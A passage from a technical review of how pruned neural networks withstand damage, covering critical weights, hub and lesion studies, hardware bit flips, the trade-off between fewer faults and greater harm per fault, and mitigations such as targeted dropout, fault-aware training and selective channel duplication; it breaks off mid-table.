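of trials. These probabilities depend on the fraction of weights that fail, so they are the same for a dense model and for a pruned one that still has all its critical weights. A test with only three or five random trials could easily miss such a collapse.

Pruning probably leaves this dependence in place. A critical weight is large and receives a large input, so both magnitude pruning and Wanda would normally keep it. Retraining might spread its function across other weights, but Yu and colleagues found critical weights in the same positions after models were further trained to follow instructions. Nobody seems to have tested whether pruned language models rely on such weights more or less than dense ones.

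### Random errors with one fatal hit

Bit flips can also expose a single point of failure, where one fault is enough to ruin the output. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) stored most of the weights of OPT-125M as 8-bit integers and flipped each bit of those weights with a probability of 0.03%, which is roughly 200,000 flips per trial for a model of this size. Perplexity stayed close to normal in most of the 500 trials, but it rose above 100 in 26 of them (5.2%) and reached 6,442 in the worst.

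Liu and Chen traced some of these collapses and found that a single flip could reproduce the failure. The model could therefore survive about 200,000 flips in one trial and fail because of one flip in another. The outcome depended on the size of the affected weight's input, which also matters in pruning. In the cases they traced, the faulty weights all received an input that reached about 6, while neighbouring inputs mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. A flip there did about 30 times as much harm as the same flip would have done to a weight with a neighbouring input.

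OPT-125M wasn't pruned, and how pruning would change these failures is an open question. The pruning method Wanda would keep most of the weights that multiply an unusually large input. At 50% sparsity, these weights' share of the remaining weights would roughly double, so each flip in a remaining weight would be more likely to be fatal. But the expected number of fatal flips would stay about the same if the device stores only the remaining weights and every bit has the same chance of flipping.

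### Networks with hubs

Network scientists have long studied how random and targeted damage differ in systems such as the Internet. In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, Albert, Jeong and Barabási compared two simulated networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one, all nodes had similar numbers of links, while in the other, a few hubs had many links and most nodes had very few. They measured the average number of steps on the shortest path between two nodes, and how many nodes they could remove before the network broke into small pieces.

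| | Similar numbers of links | A few hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Path length after losing a random 5% of nodes | Somewhat longer | Unchanged |
| Path length after losing the 5% with the most links | Much the same as after random loss | Doubled |
| Random loss that breaks up the network | 28% | No clear threshold |
| Loss of the most connected nodes that breaks it up | 28% | 18% |

Random loss rarely removes hubs because there are so few of them. In a map of the Internet, removing a random 2.5% of the nodes did not affect path length, but removing the 2.5% with the most links more than tripled it.

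The result doesn't apply directly to the image classifiers described earlier. Signals in those networks cross a fixed number of layers, so losing a unit doesn't make their paths longer. Losing a hub also removes its contribution to the calculation, which path lengths don't measure.

Sparse training can nevertheless create hubs. *Scalable Training of Artificial Neural Networks with Adaptive Sparse Connectivity* (2017) describes networks trained with SET, whose connections started random and became more concentrated in hubs during training if the networks had enough units. Sulyok and colleagues' networks may therefore also have hubs, but the researchers removed links by weight and didn't remove the most connected units.

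Two studies of simulated neurons compared losing hubs with losing the same number of links at random, with conflicting results. In *On the Importance of Hubs in Hopfield Complex Neuronal Networks under Attack*, Rodrigues, Barbosa and Costa damaged associative memories with 800 units and about 160 links per unit. Removing the most connected units first hurt hub-dominated networks more than randomly connected ones. But recall suffered even more when the same number of links was removed at random instead of by removing a hub. Rodrigues and colleagues explain that each unit stores one digit of every pattern, so losing a hub mainly spoils one digit, while scattered losses weaken many.

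*Stochastic Dynamics of Large-Scale Motif-Embedded Spiking Neuronal Networks* (2026) reports the opposite for a network that has to pass on a signal. Removing the 7.5% of excitatory neurons with the most connections did more harm than removing the same number of neurons at random, or the same number of connections. The difference in task may explain the disagreement, since a hub that relays signals for many other neurons is harder to replace than one that mainly stores its own digit. An image classifier also has to pass signals forward, so it might behave more like this network, but that is a guess.

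### Simulated brain lesions

A part of a network can be critical without having many links. Alstott, Breakspear and colleagues (2009), in *Modeling the Impact of Lesions in the Human Brain*, used brain scans of five people to build a network of 998 small regions of the cortex. They removed regions one at a time in several different orders:

| Order of removal | Regions lost before the network split |
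|---|---|
| Random | Almost all |
| Most links first | About three quarters |
| Most central first | 164 (16%) |

A region is central if many of the shortest paths between other regions pass through it. Alstott and colleagues also scrambled the network's links while keeping the number at each region the same. The scrambled network stayed connected until they had removed more than 700 regions, even when they started with the most central ones. Since each region had the same number of links in both networks, the original was more vulnerable because of where its links ran.

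They then simulated brain activity after removing 50 neighbouring regions, about 5% of the cortex, in different places. Depending on the location, the damage changed how closely activity was related in between 830 and 26,384 pairs of surviving regions. Damage along the brain's midline tended to have widespread effects, while damage to areas for sensation and movement had smaller ones. The simulation doesn't predict changes in behaviour, so damage with a small effect in the model could still be a serious injury for a person.

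In a pruned network, the equivalent of a central region would be a unit or weight that connects parts with few other connections between them. Magnitude pruning selects weights by size alone, so it could create such a bottleneck by removing several small weights that together provided another route. Ranking the remaining weights by size might not reveal the bottleneck.

### Whether modules confine damage

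A network with few links between its parts might also have an advantage, because damage to one part could leave the others working. Filan, Hod and colleagues (2020), in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, looked for such parts in image classifiers with four layers of 256 units, pruned to 90% sparsity with further training. They divided each network into four groups of units, using a method that looks for strong connections within groups and weak ones between them. For each group they calculated

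strength of its connections to other groups / total strength of its units' connections,

where strength is the sum of the absolute weights. A result of zero would mean that the group is completely separate. The next table gives the average over the four groups. For comparison, Filan and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer 320 times and divided up the shuffled networks in the same way. They trained some of the networks with dropout.

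| Images | Dropout | Share leaving the group | Share after shuffling | Networks more modular than all their shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | no | 50% | 51% | 7 of 10 |
| Digits | yes | 46% | 51% | 10 of 10 |
| Clothing | no | 47% | 50% | 10 of 10 |
| Clothing | yes | 43% | 50% | 10 of 10 |
| Small photographs | no | 52% | 50% | 1 of 10 |
| Small photographs | yes | 46% | 50% | 9 of 10 |

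Most of the pruned networks were more modular than chance would predict, but the differences were small. Around half of each group's connection strength went to other groups, and Filan and colleagues call the networks "rather monolithic". Part of the modularity comes from sparsity alone. In networks trained on random images with random labels, which learned nothing, pruning lowered the share of connection strength leaving each group from 58% to 52%, the same as in their shuffled versions. A follow-up, *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), extended the measurements to convolutional networks and again found that training often makes networks more modular.

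In another test, Filan and colleagues divided one network, trained on the clothing images with dropout, into ten modules. They silenced each module's units in a single layer and compared the result with silencing the same number of randomly chosen units in that layer. For several modules, accuracy fell by more than one percentage point and by more than in any of 100 random trials.

When the researchers silenced two modules in different layers, silencing one sometimes made little difference if the other was already silent. They took this as a sign that one module supplies the other with information. If so, damage to the supplier also makes the receiver useless, so the harm spreads beyond the module where it began.

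*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) comes closer to testing whether damage stays confined, because it measures how much accuracy each class of image loses when a group of units is silenced. If only a few classes lose accuracy, the rest of the network still works. However, the test was meant to show whether groups specialise, and a specialised group can be the only part of the network that recognises its classes.

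In simpler models, modules can limit damage. *Modular Random Boolean Networks* (2011) studies networks of units that switch on and off according to random rules. When there are few enough links between modules, a disturbance on average stays in the module where it began, even if it spreads chaotically there. More separation isn't always better, however. *Modular organization enhances the robustness of attractor network dynamics* (2011) found that associative memory networks could recover their stored patterns from the widest range of starting states at one particular degree of modularity.

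Neither model is a trained classifier, and the groups in Filan and colleagues' pruned networks are far less separate than modules joined by only a few links. No one has tested whether modules in a pruned network confine damage. An experimenter could damage one module, measure how much the outputs of the others change, and repeat the test in a dense network of equal accuracy.

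## Bit errors in hardware: fragility per fault against fewer faults

Bit errors change the numbers a device stores or computes, and the effect of a single error can range from none to ruining every answer. Pruning reduces the number of faults but makes each one more harmful, so whether it makes a network more resistant to bit errors overall depends on the hardware as well as the network.

### How bits flip

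A memory cell stores a bit as a small electric charge. When a neutron, an alpha particle or a cosmic ray passes through the chip, it can disturb the charge enough to flip the bit, which engineers call a single event upset. The cell still works, and the error disappears when the device writes a new value to it. Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2024), in *Designing DNNs for a trade-off between robustness and processing performance*, explain that smaller transistors and lower voltages make chips more sensitive to these upsets. Memory is especially exposed because it takes up much of the chip and holds little charge per bit. Heat, wear and a supply voltage set too low can also cause errors, and errors from a worn-out cell may be permanent.

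How long an error lasts depends on where it occurs. A flipped bit in a stored weight affects every image until the device reloads the weight, while one in a register that holds a number for a single step of a calculation affects at most one image.

Researchers can cause bit errors by putting a chip in a beam of neutrons. This is realistic, but it doesn't reveal which bit flipped (Goldstein, 2022, *Resilient and Secure Deep Learning-Oriented Microarchitectures*). Most researchers flip bits in software instead. According to *On the resilience of INT8 Quantized Neural Networks on Low-Power RISC-V Devices* (Porsia, Perlo and colleagues, 2025), these simulations usually leave out hardware details.

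A large network has too many bits to test one by one, so researchers test a random sample. If a share p of all possible flips causes errors, the sample size needed to measure p to within a margin e is about

t² p(1 − p) / e²,

where t is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With the most cautious assumption, p = 0.5, and a margin of 2.5 percentage points, this gives 1,537 flips, however large the network is. That margin is too wide for rare failures. If only one flip in 300 changes the answer, a sample of this size would contain about five of them.

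### Exponent bits and low-order bits

A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. Its value is normally

± (1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 127).

Flipping a fraction bit changes the number by half its size at most. Flipping an exponent bit multiplies or divides it by a power of two that can be enormous. These are some of the possible results for a weight of 0.1:

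| Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|
| Last fraction bit | 0.1, to seven decimal places |
| First fraction bit | 0.069 |
| Sign bit | −0.1 |
| Exponent bit worth 4 | 1.6 |
| Exponent bit worth 64 | 5 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Exponent bit worth 128 | 3 × 10³⁷ |

The flip that leaves 5 × 10⁻²¹ has almost the same effect as deleting the connection. The last flip can swamp everything else in the network. Every weight smaller than 2 has a 0 in its top exponent bit, so a flip there always makes the weight far larger. If the weight is between 1 and 2, the result is infinity or "not a number", the code for an undefined result, because the format reserves that exponent for those two values.

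Tests on real networks match this arithmetic. Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2025), in *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection*, examined networks that label every pixel of a road scene as road, vegetation, sky and so on. More than 99.9% of their weights were smaller than 2. Flips in the top exponent bit did the most harm, and flips in the fraction did almost none. When a top exponent bit flipped in a positive bias in the last layer, the network gave every pixel the label tied to that bias. When the bias was negative, the network never used that label again.

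Integers have no exponent, so the worst flip in an 8-bit weight changes it by 128 steps, or half the full range. For a B-bit integer whose bits each flip with probability p, Bacellar and colleagues derive an error with a variance of

p(1 − p)(4ᴮ − 1) / 3,

measured in squared steps. This is the sum of the squares of the digits' values, 1, 4, 16 and so on, multiplied by p(1 − p). The leading digit accounts for three quarters of it.

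### The break-even point

Suppose that pruning leaves a fraction f of the original faults and makes each one h times as likely to change the answer. The number of failures per hour is then f × h times what it was, so pruning breaks even when

h = 1 / f.

With one fifth of the operations, this is the fivefold rise mentioned earlier.

The chip that Vinck and colleagues assume makes this concrete. Take a dense network whose 50 million operations per image keep that chip busy half the time, which means half an upset per hour. Pruning it to 10 million operations lowers this to a tenth of an upset. If 0.4% of upsets change the dense network's answer, the failure rates are:

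| Network | Upsets that change the answer | Failures per billion hours |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.4% | 2.0 million |
| Pruned, same harm per fault | 0.4% | 0.4 million |
| Pruned, three times the harm | 1.2% | 1.2 million |
| Pruned, five times the harm | 2.0% | 2.0 million |
| Pruned, eight times the harm | 3.2% | 3.2 million |

The gain depends on leaving the chip idle for the time saved. If an engineer uses that time to process five times as many images, the chip is as busy as before and has as many faults. If each fault does three times the harm, failures per hour would triple, although failures per image would still fall by 40%.

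### Channel pruning for satellite images

Vinck and colleagues measured both sides of this balance. They trained two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and the lighter MobileNetV2, on EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images sorted by land use. They then removed channels in ten steps, choosing them with a first-order score across the whole network. Each step took away 14.9% of the remaining channels and ended with 100 passes of retraining, so that

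0.851¹⁰ ≈ 20%

of the channels were left at the end. After further training to adapt the networks to 8-bit weights, the researchers injected 102,600 faults into each network at every stage of pruning. Each fault flipped one random bit somewhere in the calculation for one image, and counted if it changed the network's first choice of label.

As pruning shrank ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2, each fault did more harm. A growing share of the changes in their answers were also from right to wrong instead of the reverse. But the most heavily pruned networks needed less than 20% of the original operations, so faults became rarer. The calculated failure rate stayed roughly level for ResNet-18 and fell slightly for MobileNetV2. For ResNet-18, this implies that the harm per fault rose about fivefold or more, roughly offsetting the drop in faults.

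Even then, fewer than 0.3% of the 102,600 faults made a correct answer wrong. That is at most about 300 faults, so random sampling alone makes the count uncertain by roughly 6%. Retraining also varies from run to run, so MobileNetV2's slight improvement is weaker evidence than ResNet-18's lack of deterioration.

The choice of network mattered more than pruning. MobileNetV2's failure rate was a third to a half of ResNet-18's. Vinck and colleagues attribute this to MobileNetV2's many channels, which spread information widely even though the network needs little computation. The small amount of computation must also have helped directly, because their failure rate depends on the number of operations.

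These results cover faults in the arithmetic circuits and their registers. Vinck and colleagues assumed that error-correcting codes protect the main memory, since errors would otherwise build up in the stored weights. These codes store extra bits so the device can detect and repair a flipped bit. They take fairly little space and power in memory, while protecting arithmetic circuits takes a lot of both. The simulation also leaves out particles that flip several bits at once.

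Vinck and colleagues conclude that designers of space systems should favour efficient networks and could relax some of the hardware's radiation protection. They caution that a network's ordinary mistakes tend to occur on unfamiliar images, while an upset can produce a confident wrong answer on an easy one. Two systems with the same failure rate may therefore not be equally safe.

### What one fault does to a pruned network

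Studies that inject one fault at a time mostly find that pruned networks are more fragile. In *Fault Tolerance in Quantized and Pruned Convolutional Neural Networks*, Guillemé and colleagues (2025) sampled faults in image classifiers with limited-precision weights and found that more heavily pruned networks were more sensitive to faults.

Ribes, Malek and colleagues (2021) report in *Reliability Analysis of Compressed CNNs* that a single flipped bit lowered accuracy by up to 13.56 percentage points in networks compressed in three steps. They first pruned more than 87% of the weights and retrained the rest. Then they grouped similar weights, so that each connection stored only a short code pointing to a value on a shared list. Finally, they converted the values from 32-bit floating-point numbers to 4-bit or 8-bit integers.

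Their results for CaffeNet, which sorts small photographs into ten classes with about 81% accuracy, help to separate these steps. The table gives the average loss over 1,000 tests, in percentage points, when one random bit flipped in the given layer's weights or codes:

| Layer | 8-bit only | 8-bit and pruned | 8-bit, pruned and grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 0.36 | 4.66 | 4.70 |
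| Second convolutional | 7.31 | 14.91 | 13.56 |
| Third convolutional | 7.31 | 13.15 | 0.77 |
| Fully connected | 10.39 | 40.50 | 3.42 |

The largest loss, 40.50 points, came from combining pruning with 8-bit weights without grouping. Grouping probably helped because a flip in a code can only swap one value on the list for another, so it can't create a weight larger than any the layer already uses. But Ribes and colleagues assumed that the list itself was protected, and a flip there could have changed many weights at once.

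Ribes and colleagues injected one fault whatever the network's size, so their figures don't account for a pruned network having fewer bits exposed to faults. Pruned CaffeNet kept 11.7% of its weights. If each layer kept about that share and the error rate per bit were fixed, pruning would increase the expected loss only where harm per fault rose more than 8.5-fold. Harm rose 3.9-fold in the fully connected layer and about twofold in the second and third convolutional layers, so pruning would have reduced the expected loss in those three. In the first layer, harm rose 13-fold, so pruning would have increased it. The records of the remaining weights' positions would also be exposed to faults, which would offset some of the reduction in exposure in every layer.

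The networks for road scenes were much further from breaking even. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues removed whole channels and retrained the networks, letting their accuracy measures fall by at most 1.5 points. They compared three functions that units can apply to their sums: ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero; the sigmoid; and an approximation of the sigmoid that is made of straight lines and easier to compute.

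| Function | Weights before pruning | Weights after | Pixels changed per flip, before | Pixels changed per flip, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 31.1 million | 0.32 million | 4.21% | 6.16% |
| Straight-line sigmoid | 31.1 million | 1.47 million | 2.30% | 3.36% |
| Sigmoid | 31.1 million | 1.38 million | 2.55% | 2.87% |

The harm per bit flip rose by less than half, while the number of weights fell by a factor of 21 to 97. For the ReLU network, a fixed error rate per bit would change about 1/66 as many pixels as before. This estimate is rough because the researchers injected similar numbers of faults into small and large layers, so their averages don't represent a random fault in memory. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues note that upsets are less likely in smaller models, and that the net effect depends on the circuit and the device.

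Part of the increase in harm comes from the number format. Channel pruning mostly removes weights close to zero, so a higher proportion of the remaining weights are between 1 and 2. In that range, a flip in the top exponent bit gives infinity or an undefined result. In the ReLU network, this proportion rose from 8.1% to 12.7%. The average share of pixels changed by a flip in that bit rose from 35% to 51%.

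### Counting the faults that would occur

Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Reliability Evaluation of Compressed Deep Learning Models*, accounted for exposure and reported that pruning could make a system up to nine times as resilient. According to Goldstein's thesis, the team flipped bits in the stored weights of AlexNet, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 and ran all 50,000 ImageNet test images five times for each setting. The pruned networks' accuracy was within one point of the dense networks' accuracy.

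Goldstein first gave dense and pruned networks the same number of faults, and the pruned ones did worse, especially with integer weights. He then gave a network with 70% sparsity only 30% as many faults as the dense one, and its failure rate fell. For a cautious estimate of the benefit, he divided the failure rate by the reduction in weights, and for an optimistic one he divided it again by the reduction in operations. In ResNet-50 at 71% sparsity, weights fell by a factor of 3.41 and operations by a factor of 2.21, so the failure rate would fall by a factor of 3.4 to 7.5.

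The measured rates fell within such ranges, but this isn't independent confirmation, because injecting 30% of the faults should cause about 30% of the failures, which is nearly the same calculation as dividing by 3.41. The optimistic end also assumes that the weights are exposed only while the network is running. That makes sense if the chip loads them for each image, but if they stay in memory between images, running the network faster doesn't reduce the time in which a particle can hit them.

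All of this gain depends on hardware that neither stores nor processes the zeros. Goldstein concludes that, without such hardware, pruning can make a system less reliable, because the critical weights are more exposed and nothing else has improved.

Gao, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability evaluation of FPGA based pruned neural networks*, found a similar benefit when they ran VGG16 on real reprogrammable chips. They flipped bits in the network's weights at fixed error rates, so the number of flips was proportional to the number of weights, and averaged 500 random trials for each rate. They tested magnitude pruning at up to 70% and filter pruning at up to about 80%. With both methods, the more heavily pruned networks kept higher accuracy.

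The advantage was smaller for filter pruning. It removed filters only from layers where pruning did little harm, so it kept more weights in the sensitive layers. Even in the layers it pruned, errors did more harm than after magnitude pruning, probably because only the important filters were left. A method better at preserving accuracy can therefore leave a network more sensitive to errors.

### Separating pruning from precision

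Engineers often prune a network and reduce its precision together, which makes it easy to credit one with the effect of the other. Goldstein and colleagues' largest figure, a 108.7-fold gain in resilience, comes from doing both. Switching from 32-bit floating-point numbers to 16-bit integers alone gave a 27.4-fold gain, so pruning added a factor of about four.

In the ReLU road-scene network, pruning raised the average share of pixels changed per bit flip from 4.21% to 6.16%, but converting the pruned network to integers lowered it to 0.76%. After the conversion, only the biases, which were still 32 bits long, remained sensitive. Sabbagh, Gongye and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Fault Resiliency of Compressed Deep Neural Networks*, report that reducing weights all the way to a single bit made two image classifiers 10,000 times as resilient.

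Ribes and colleagues found the reverse. With 32-bit floating-point weights, none of their networks lost more than one point from a single flip, whether pruned or not, while networks with integer weights lost much more. They suggest that most flips in a 32-bit number hit harmless bits and that later calculations remove the effects of some others. For instance, a ReLU unit turns a huge negative sum into zero, and in their software a comparison can discard an undefined number. This may explain why the floating-point networks lost so little, but not why the integer ones lost so much. Gao and colleagues pruned 50% or 70% of VGG16's 8-bit weights by magnitude, then flipped three in every 10,000 weight bits in one layer at a time, and found no loss. At that rate, a layer with 100,000 remaining weights would contain about 240 flipped bits.

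The way of counting faults also affects comparisons between integers of different lengths. Suppose that the integers cover the same range R of weight values, so that each step is R / 2ᴮ. Bacellar and colleagues' variance then becomes

p(1 − p) R² (1 − 4⁻ᴮ) / 3,

which is almost the same for 4 bits as for 16. Each weight has one leading digit in either case, and the extra digits add only small errors. If a test flips exactly one random bit, however, the average squared error is about

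R² / (3B),

which is four times larger for 4-bit weights than for 16-bit ones, because a flip is more likely to hit an important digit. This fits Goldstein's finding that single flips did more harm in 8-bit networks than in 16-bit ones. It doesn't account for everything. At fixed error rates, Gao and colleagues found 8-bit weights clearly more reliable than 6-bit ones, while Bacellar and colleagues found that lower precision was consistently better.

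### Sparse and dense networks of equal size

Bacellar and colleagues compared networks with 0% to 99% sparsity that took up the same amount of storage, so the sparser ones had no advantage from being smaller. The networks had one hidden layer and 32-bit floating-point weights, and were trained on small tasks such as reading digits and recognising spoken keywords. The researchers flipped each bit independently with a given probability and ran about 100 trials for each setting. Networks with 90% sparsity or more consistently did better than dense ones and collapsed only at higher error rates.

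Bacellar and colleagues explain this with their formula for the squared error in a unit's sum, which has one term that grows with k and another that grows with k². But k is the number of nonzero inputs, while the experiment varied the number of nonzero weights. When an input is zero, an error in its weight doesn't affect the sum for that image. A weight of zero can't add an error if the device doesn't store it, but if the device does store it, its bits can still flip. A 32-bit zero becomes 2 when its top exponent bit flips, and an 8-bit zero can become −128. The formula therefore supports the result only for storage formats that leave out the zeros.

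At equal storage, the sparse networks have more units with fewer connections each. One possible reason for their advantage is that an error in a hidden unit reaches fewer outputs. In a dense network that reads digits, a hidden unit with an enormous output distorts the scores of all ten digits. If 90% of the last layer's weights are missing, it distorts only one score on average. Bacellar and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They describe flipping bits in the weights but not in the records of the weights' positions, where an error would attach a weight to the wrong input.

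Another test by Bacellar and colleagues supports the case for smaller networks. At a rate of one flip per 100,000 bits, a digit reader with 1,024 hidden units lost nearly 40% of its accuracy, while one with 64 units held up well. They see this as confirmation that average errors add up faster in wide layers, but the number of faults alone could explain it. The wide network has about 813,000 weights and the narrow one 51,000. At that rate, the top exponent bit would flip in about eight of the wide network's weights per trial, and in about one of the narrow network's weights every two trials.

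### Why the results can all be right

The studies measured different quantities on different hardware:

| Study | Where the faults occurred | Number of faults | Effect of pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guillemé and colleagues | Limited-precision networks | One per run | More sensitive |
| Ribes and colleagues | Remaining weights or their codes | One per run | Usually larger losses with integer weights |
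| Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues | Stored weights | One per run | More pixels changed |
| Goldstein and colleagues | Stored weights | Fewer in smaller networks | Up to nine times as resilient |
| Gao and colleagues | Stored weights | Proportional to weights | Higher accuracy |
| Vinck and colleagues | Arithmetic circuits | Proportional to operations | Level or slightly fewer failures |
| Bacellar and colleagues | Stored weights | Equal storage | Later collapse at 90% sparsity or more |

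Tests with one fault per run measure h, the rise in harm per fault. Goldstein, Gao, Vinck and their colleagues measured or estimated f × h, the change in the number of failures. If each fault does three times as much harm (h = 3) but the pruned network has only a fifth as many faults (f = 0.2), it is three times as fragile in single-fault tests and fails 40% less often in service.

Where faults strike also matters, because pruning reduces exposure more in some parts of a device than in others. Removing weights leaves fewer memory bits exposed, and removing operations shortens the time in which an upset can spoil a calculation. AlexNet lost eight ninths of its weights but only two thirds of its arithmetic, so pruning it would break even if each memory fault became nine times as harmful, or each arithmetic fault three times as harmful.

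Pruning doesn't shrink some parts of a chip, such as the configuration memory that determines how a reprogrammable chip's circuits connect. A flipped bit there changes the circuit until the device reloads its settings. Gao and colleagues tested hundreds of thousands of these bits one at a time, using 56 boards for a month. About 30% of the flips affected the network's output. Of those, more than 70% left the original network's accuracy above 90%, and fewer than 14% brought it below 15%.

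All versions of VGG16 ran on the same circuit, so pruning couldn't reduce the number of faults. Fewer bit flips were nearly harmless after magnitude pruning than in the original network, and the number fell further as pruning increased. After filter pruning, more flips were nearly harmless than in the original. Gao and colleagues attribute the difference to how each network used the circuit. After magnitude pruning, the chip still processed the zeroed weights, and a faulty circuit could turn those zeros into errors. The sums also had fewer nonzero terms to outweigh such errors. Filter pruning removed whole calculations, so the chip used the faulty circuit less often.

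## Making pruned networks tolerate damage

Engineers can prepare a network for damage while training it, protect its most important parts after pruning, or retrain it once something has failed. Most experiments on these methods used unpruned networks, so it is often uncertain how well the methods would work on pruned ones.

### Dropout, random and targeted

Dropout, the random silencing of units during training, uses no extra energy once the network is running. El-Mhamdi and colleagues tried ten dropout rates, from zero to 6%, in small digit-recognition networks whose first-layer units later failed with a probability of 5%. Dropout rates close to the failure rate made the damaged networks' outputs more accurate.

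Ordinary dropout doesn't prepare a network especially well for pruning, because pruning removes small weights rather than random ones. Gomez, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Sparse Networks Using Targeted Dropout*, changed the method to match. At each training step, it works as follows:

1. Rank each unit's incoming weights by absolute value.
2. Mark the smallest as candidates, up to a chosen share γ.
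3. Set each candidate to zero with probability α, for this step only.
4. Update the network as usual.

On average, a share γα of the weights is missing at each step. The choice is random so that a small weight can still grow and stop being a candidate if it proves useful.

The earlier calculation for a single unit helps to explain the effect. Suppose that the correct output is T, the large weights contribute B in total, and the candidates contribute c₁, c₂ and so on, with a total of C. The expected squared error is

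(T − B − (1 − α)C)² + α(1 − α)Σcᵢ².

Training can bring this to zero by shrinking every candidate to zero and leaving all the computation to the large weights (B = T). Ordinary dropout instead favours spreading the computation evenly.

Gomez and colleagues tested this on ResNet-32, a classifier of small photographs. They removed the smallest weights and measured accuracy without retraining:

| Weights removed | No dropout | Ordinary dropout | Targeted dropout |
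|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.7% | 93.6% | 92.5% |
| 50% | 92.2% | 93.1% | 92.5% |
| 70% | 81.9% | 72.3% | 92.6% |
| 90% | 14.6% | 10.1% | 92.5% |

The network trained with targeted dropout could lose 90% of its weights with almost no loss of accuracy, but only because it hardly used them. Training never dropped the largest 10%, which encouraged heavier reliance on them and didn't prepare the network to lose them. Only those weights remain after pruning, so any weight fault would hit one that was always present during training. Gomez and colleagues didn't test random faults or the loss of the largest weights.

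Dropout doesn't always help networks withstand the loss of units either. A ResNet-32 trained with a random 25% of its units silenced at each step fell to 25.1% accuracy after the smallest 20% were removed, compared with 80.3% for a network trained without dropout. One possible reason is that dropout implementations usually scale up the remaining outputs during training to keep the total signal steady, and nothing does this after pruning.

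### Training with the expected faults

Dropout simulates missing parts, but faulty hardware can also produce wrong values. Fault-aware training imitates the errors engineers expect from a particular device. *FAT* (Zahid, Gambardella and colleagues, 2020) applies it to image classifiers with one- or two-bit weights, running on reprogrammable chips. A broken circuit in such a chip can make a channel give the same value at every position in every image.

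During training, their program replaced the outputs of randomly chosen channels with one of the values a broken circuit could produce. The best results usually came from doing this in only one layer during each pass through the training images, with a probability of 5% or 10% per channel. They then tested every possible fault of this kind, one at a time, and recorded the lowest accuracy:

| Network and task | Ordinary training, no fault | Ordinary training, worst fault | Fault-aware training, no fault | Fault-aware training, worst fault |
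|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-bit weights, ten classes | 84.6% | 50.8% | 85.1% | 81.3% |
| 2-bit weights, ten classes | 88.3% | 68.0% | 89.0% | 86.1% |
| ImageNet | 54.2% | 22.8% | 54.2% | 49.9% |

Dropping whole channels during training worked about as well against these faults, with a slightly higher worst-case accuracy in four of five networks. It worked less well when the fault affected the same pixel in every channel. In one network, the worst such fault reduced accuracy to 64.9% after ordinary training, 82.5% after channel dropout and 86.6% after fault-aware training. Knowing which faults a device is likely to have therefore helps in choosing a training method.

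Zahid and colleagues' fault-aware training needed no more passes through the data than ordinary training. *ESupNNet* (2026) argues that fault-aware training can lower accuracy when there are no errors, uses a lot of energy for large networks, and rules out deploying an already tested network as it is. The energy use is a smaller problem for an engineer who has to train a new network anyway. Retraining after pruning might also be a convenient time to add simulated faults, though Zahid and colleagues didn't prune their networks.

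Training can also make corrupted weights easier to repair. In *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, Ma and Bloom (2026) trained small networks with 8-bit weights so that each unit's incoming weights nearly follow a mixture of up to 32 fixed cosine waves. When the network runs, software finds weights that are far from this pattern, fits the pattern again without them, and uses it to fill in their values. The repair doesn't need a second copy of the weights, but the device still has to reload a clean copy from time to time.

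In simulations where a third of particle strikes flipped several neighbouring bits, the device could run about twice as long between reloads before its prediction error rose by 5%. With a standard error-correcting code, it could run 1.62 times as long. When the error was allowed to rise by 50%, the device could run 1.96 times as long, compared with 1.07 times for the error-correcting code. Part of the benefit came from training with simulated damage, but switching on the repair in an already trained network reduced the extra error by a further 23%.

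Ma and Bloom's method works because the intact weights contain enough information to estimate a corrupted one. Unstructured pruning would probably interfere with it, since zeros scattered among large weights would break the smooth pattern. Removing whole units might be easier to combine with it.

### Duplicating the vulnerable channels

Engineers traditionally protect critical hardware by building three copies of everything and taking a majority vote, which more than triples the resources needed. Protecting only the critical parts takes fewer. *Timing Fragility Aware Selective Hardening of RISCV Soft Processors* (2026) reports that duplicating selected parts of a small general-purpose processor added 9% to its power use and 23% to its area, while triplicating them added 22% and 58%. However, with only two copies, a disagreement alone doesn't show which one is wrong.

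Ahmadilivani, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Effective Fault Tolerance for CNNs Using Parameter Vulnerability Based Hardening and Pruning*, get around this by checking whether each value is plausible. They first estimate which channels are most vulnerable. If Zᵢ is the network's score for class i and t is the class with the highest score, a channel's vulnerability for one image is

Σ (∂(Zᵢ − Zₜ)/∂w)² / (Zᵢ − Zₜ)²,

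summed over all the channel's weights w and all classes other than t. It is high if a small change in a weight quickly changes the gap between the winning class and another, especially if the gap is narrow.

The most vulnerable channels get a second copy. Before deployment, the researchers also record the range of values that each channel produces on the training images. An added correction layer then applies these rules:

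- If one copy is outside the range, use the other.
- If both are within the range but differ, use the smaller value.
- If both are outside the range, use zero.
- If a channel has no copy and its value is outside the range, use zero.

Using the smaller value makes sense because the most harmful bit flips create huge numbers. But if a fault lowers a channel's output without taking it out of range, the correction layer keeps the wrong value.

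Ahmadilivani and colleagues tested three networks that classify small photographs by flipping bits in their stored 32-bit weights, including those in the added layers. An unprotected AlexNet lost 26 points of accuracy at a rate of five flips per ten million bits. With the range checks and 15% of the channels duplicated, it lost less than 5 points at a rate 200 times higher. The improvement was similar for VGG-16 and larger for VGG-11.

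Most of this protection came from the range checks. Without duplicated channels, the networks lost less than 4 points at the same high error rates, and the checks made them at most 11.4% slower. Duplicating 15% of the channels reduced the remaining loss by 17% to 38% and added another 6.7% to 12% to the running time.

To pay for the protection, the researchers pruned the least vulnerable channels and retrained each network for ten passes before hardening it. They set the amount of pruning so that accuracy stayed within one point of the original:

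| | AlexNet | VGG-11 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
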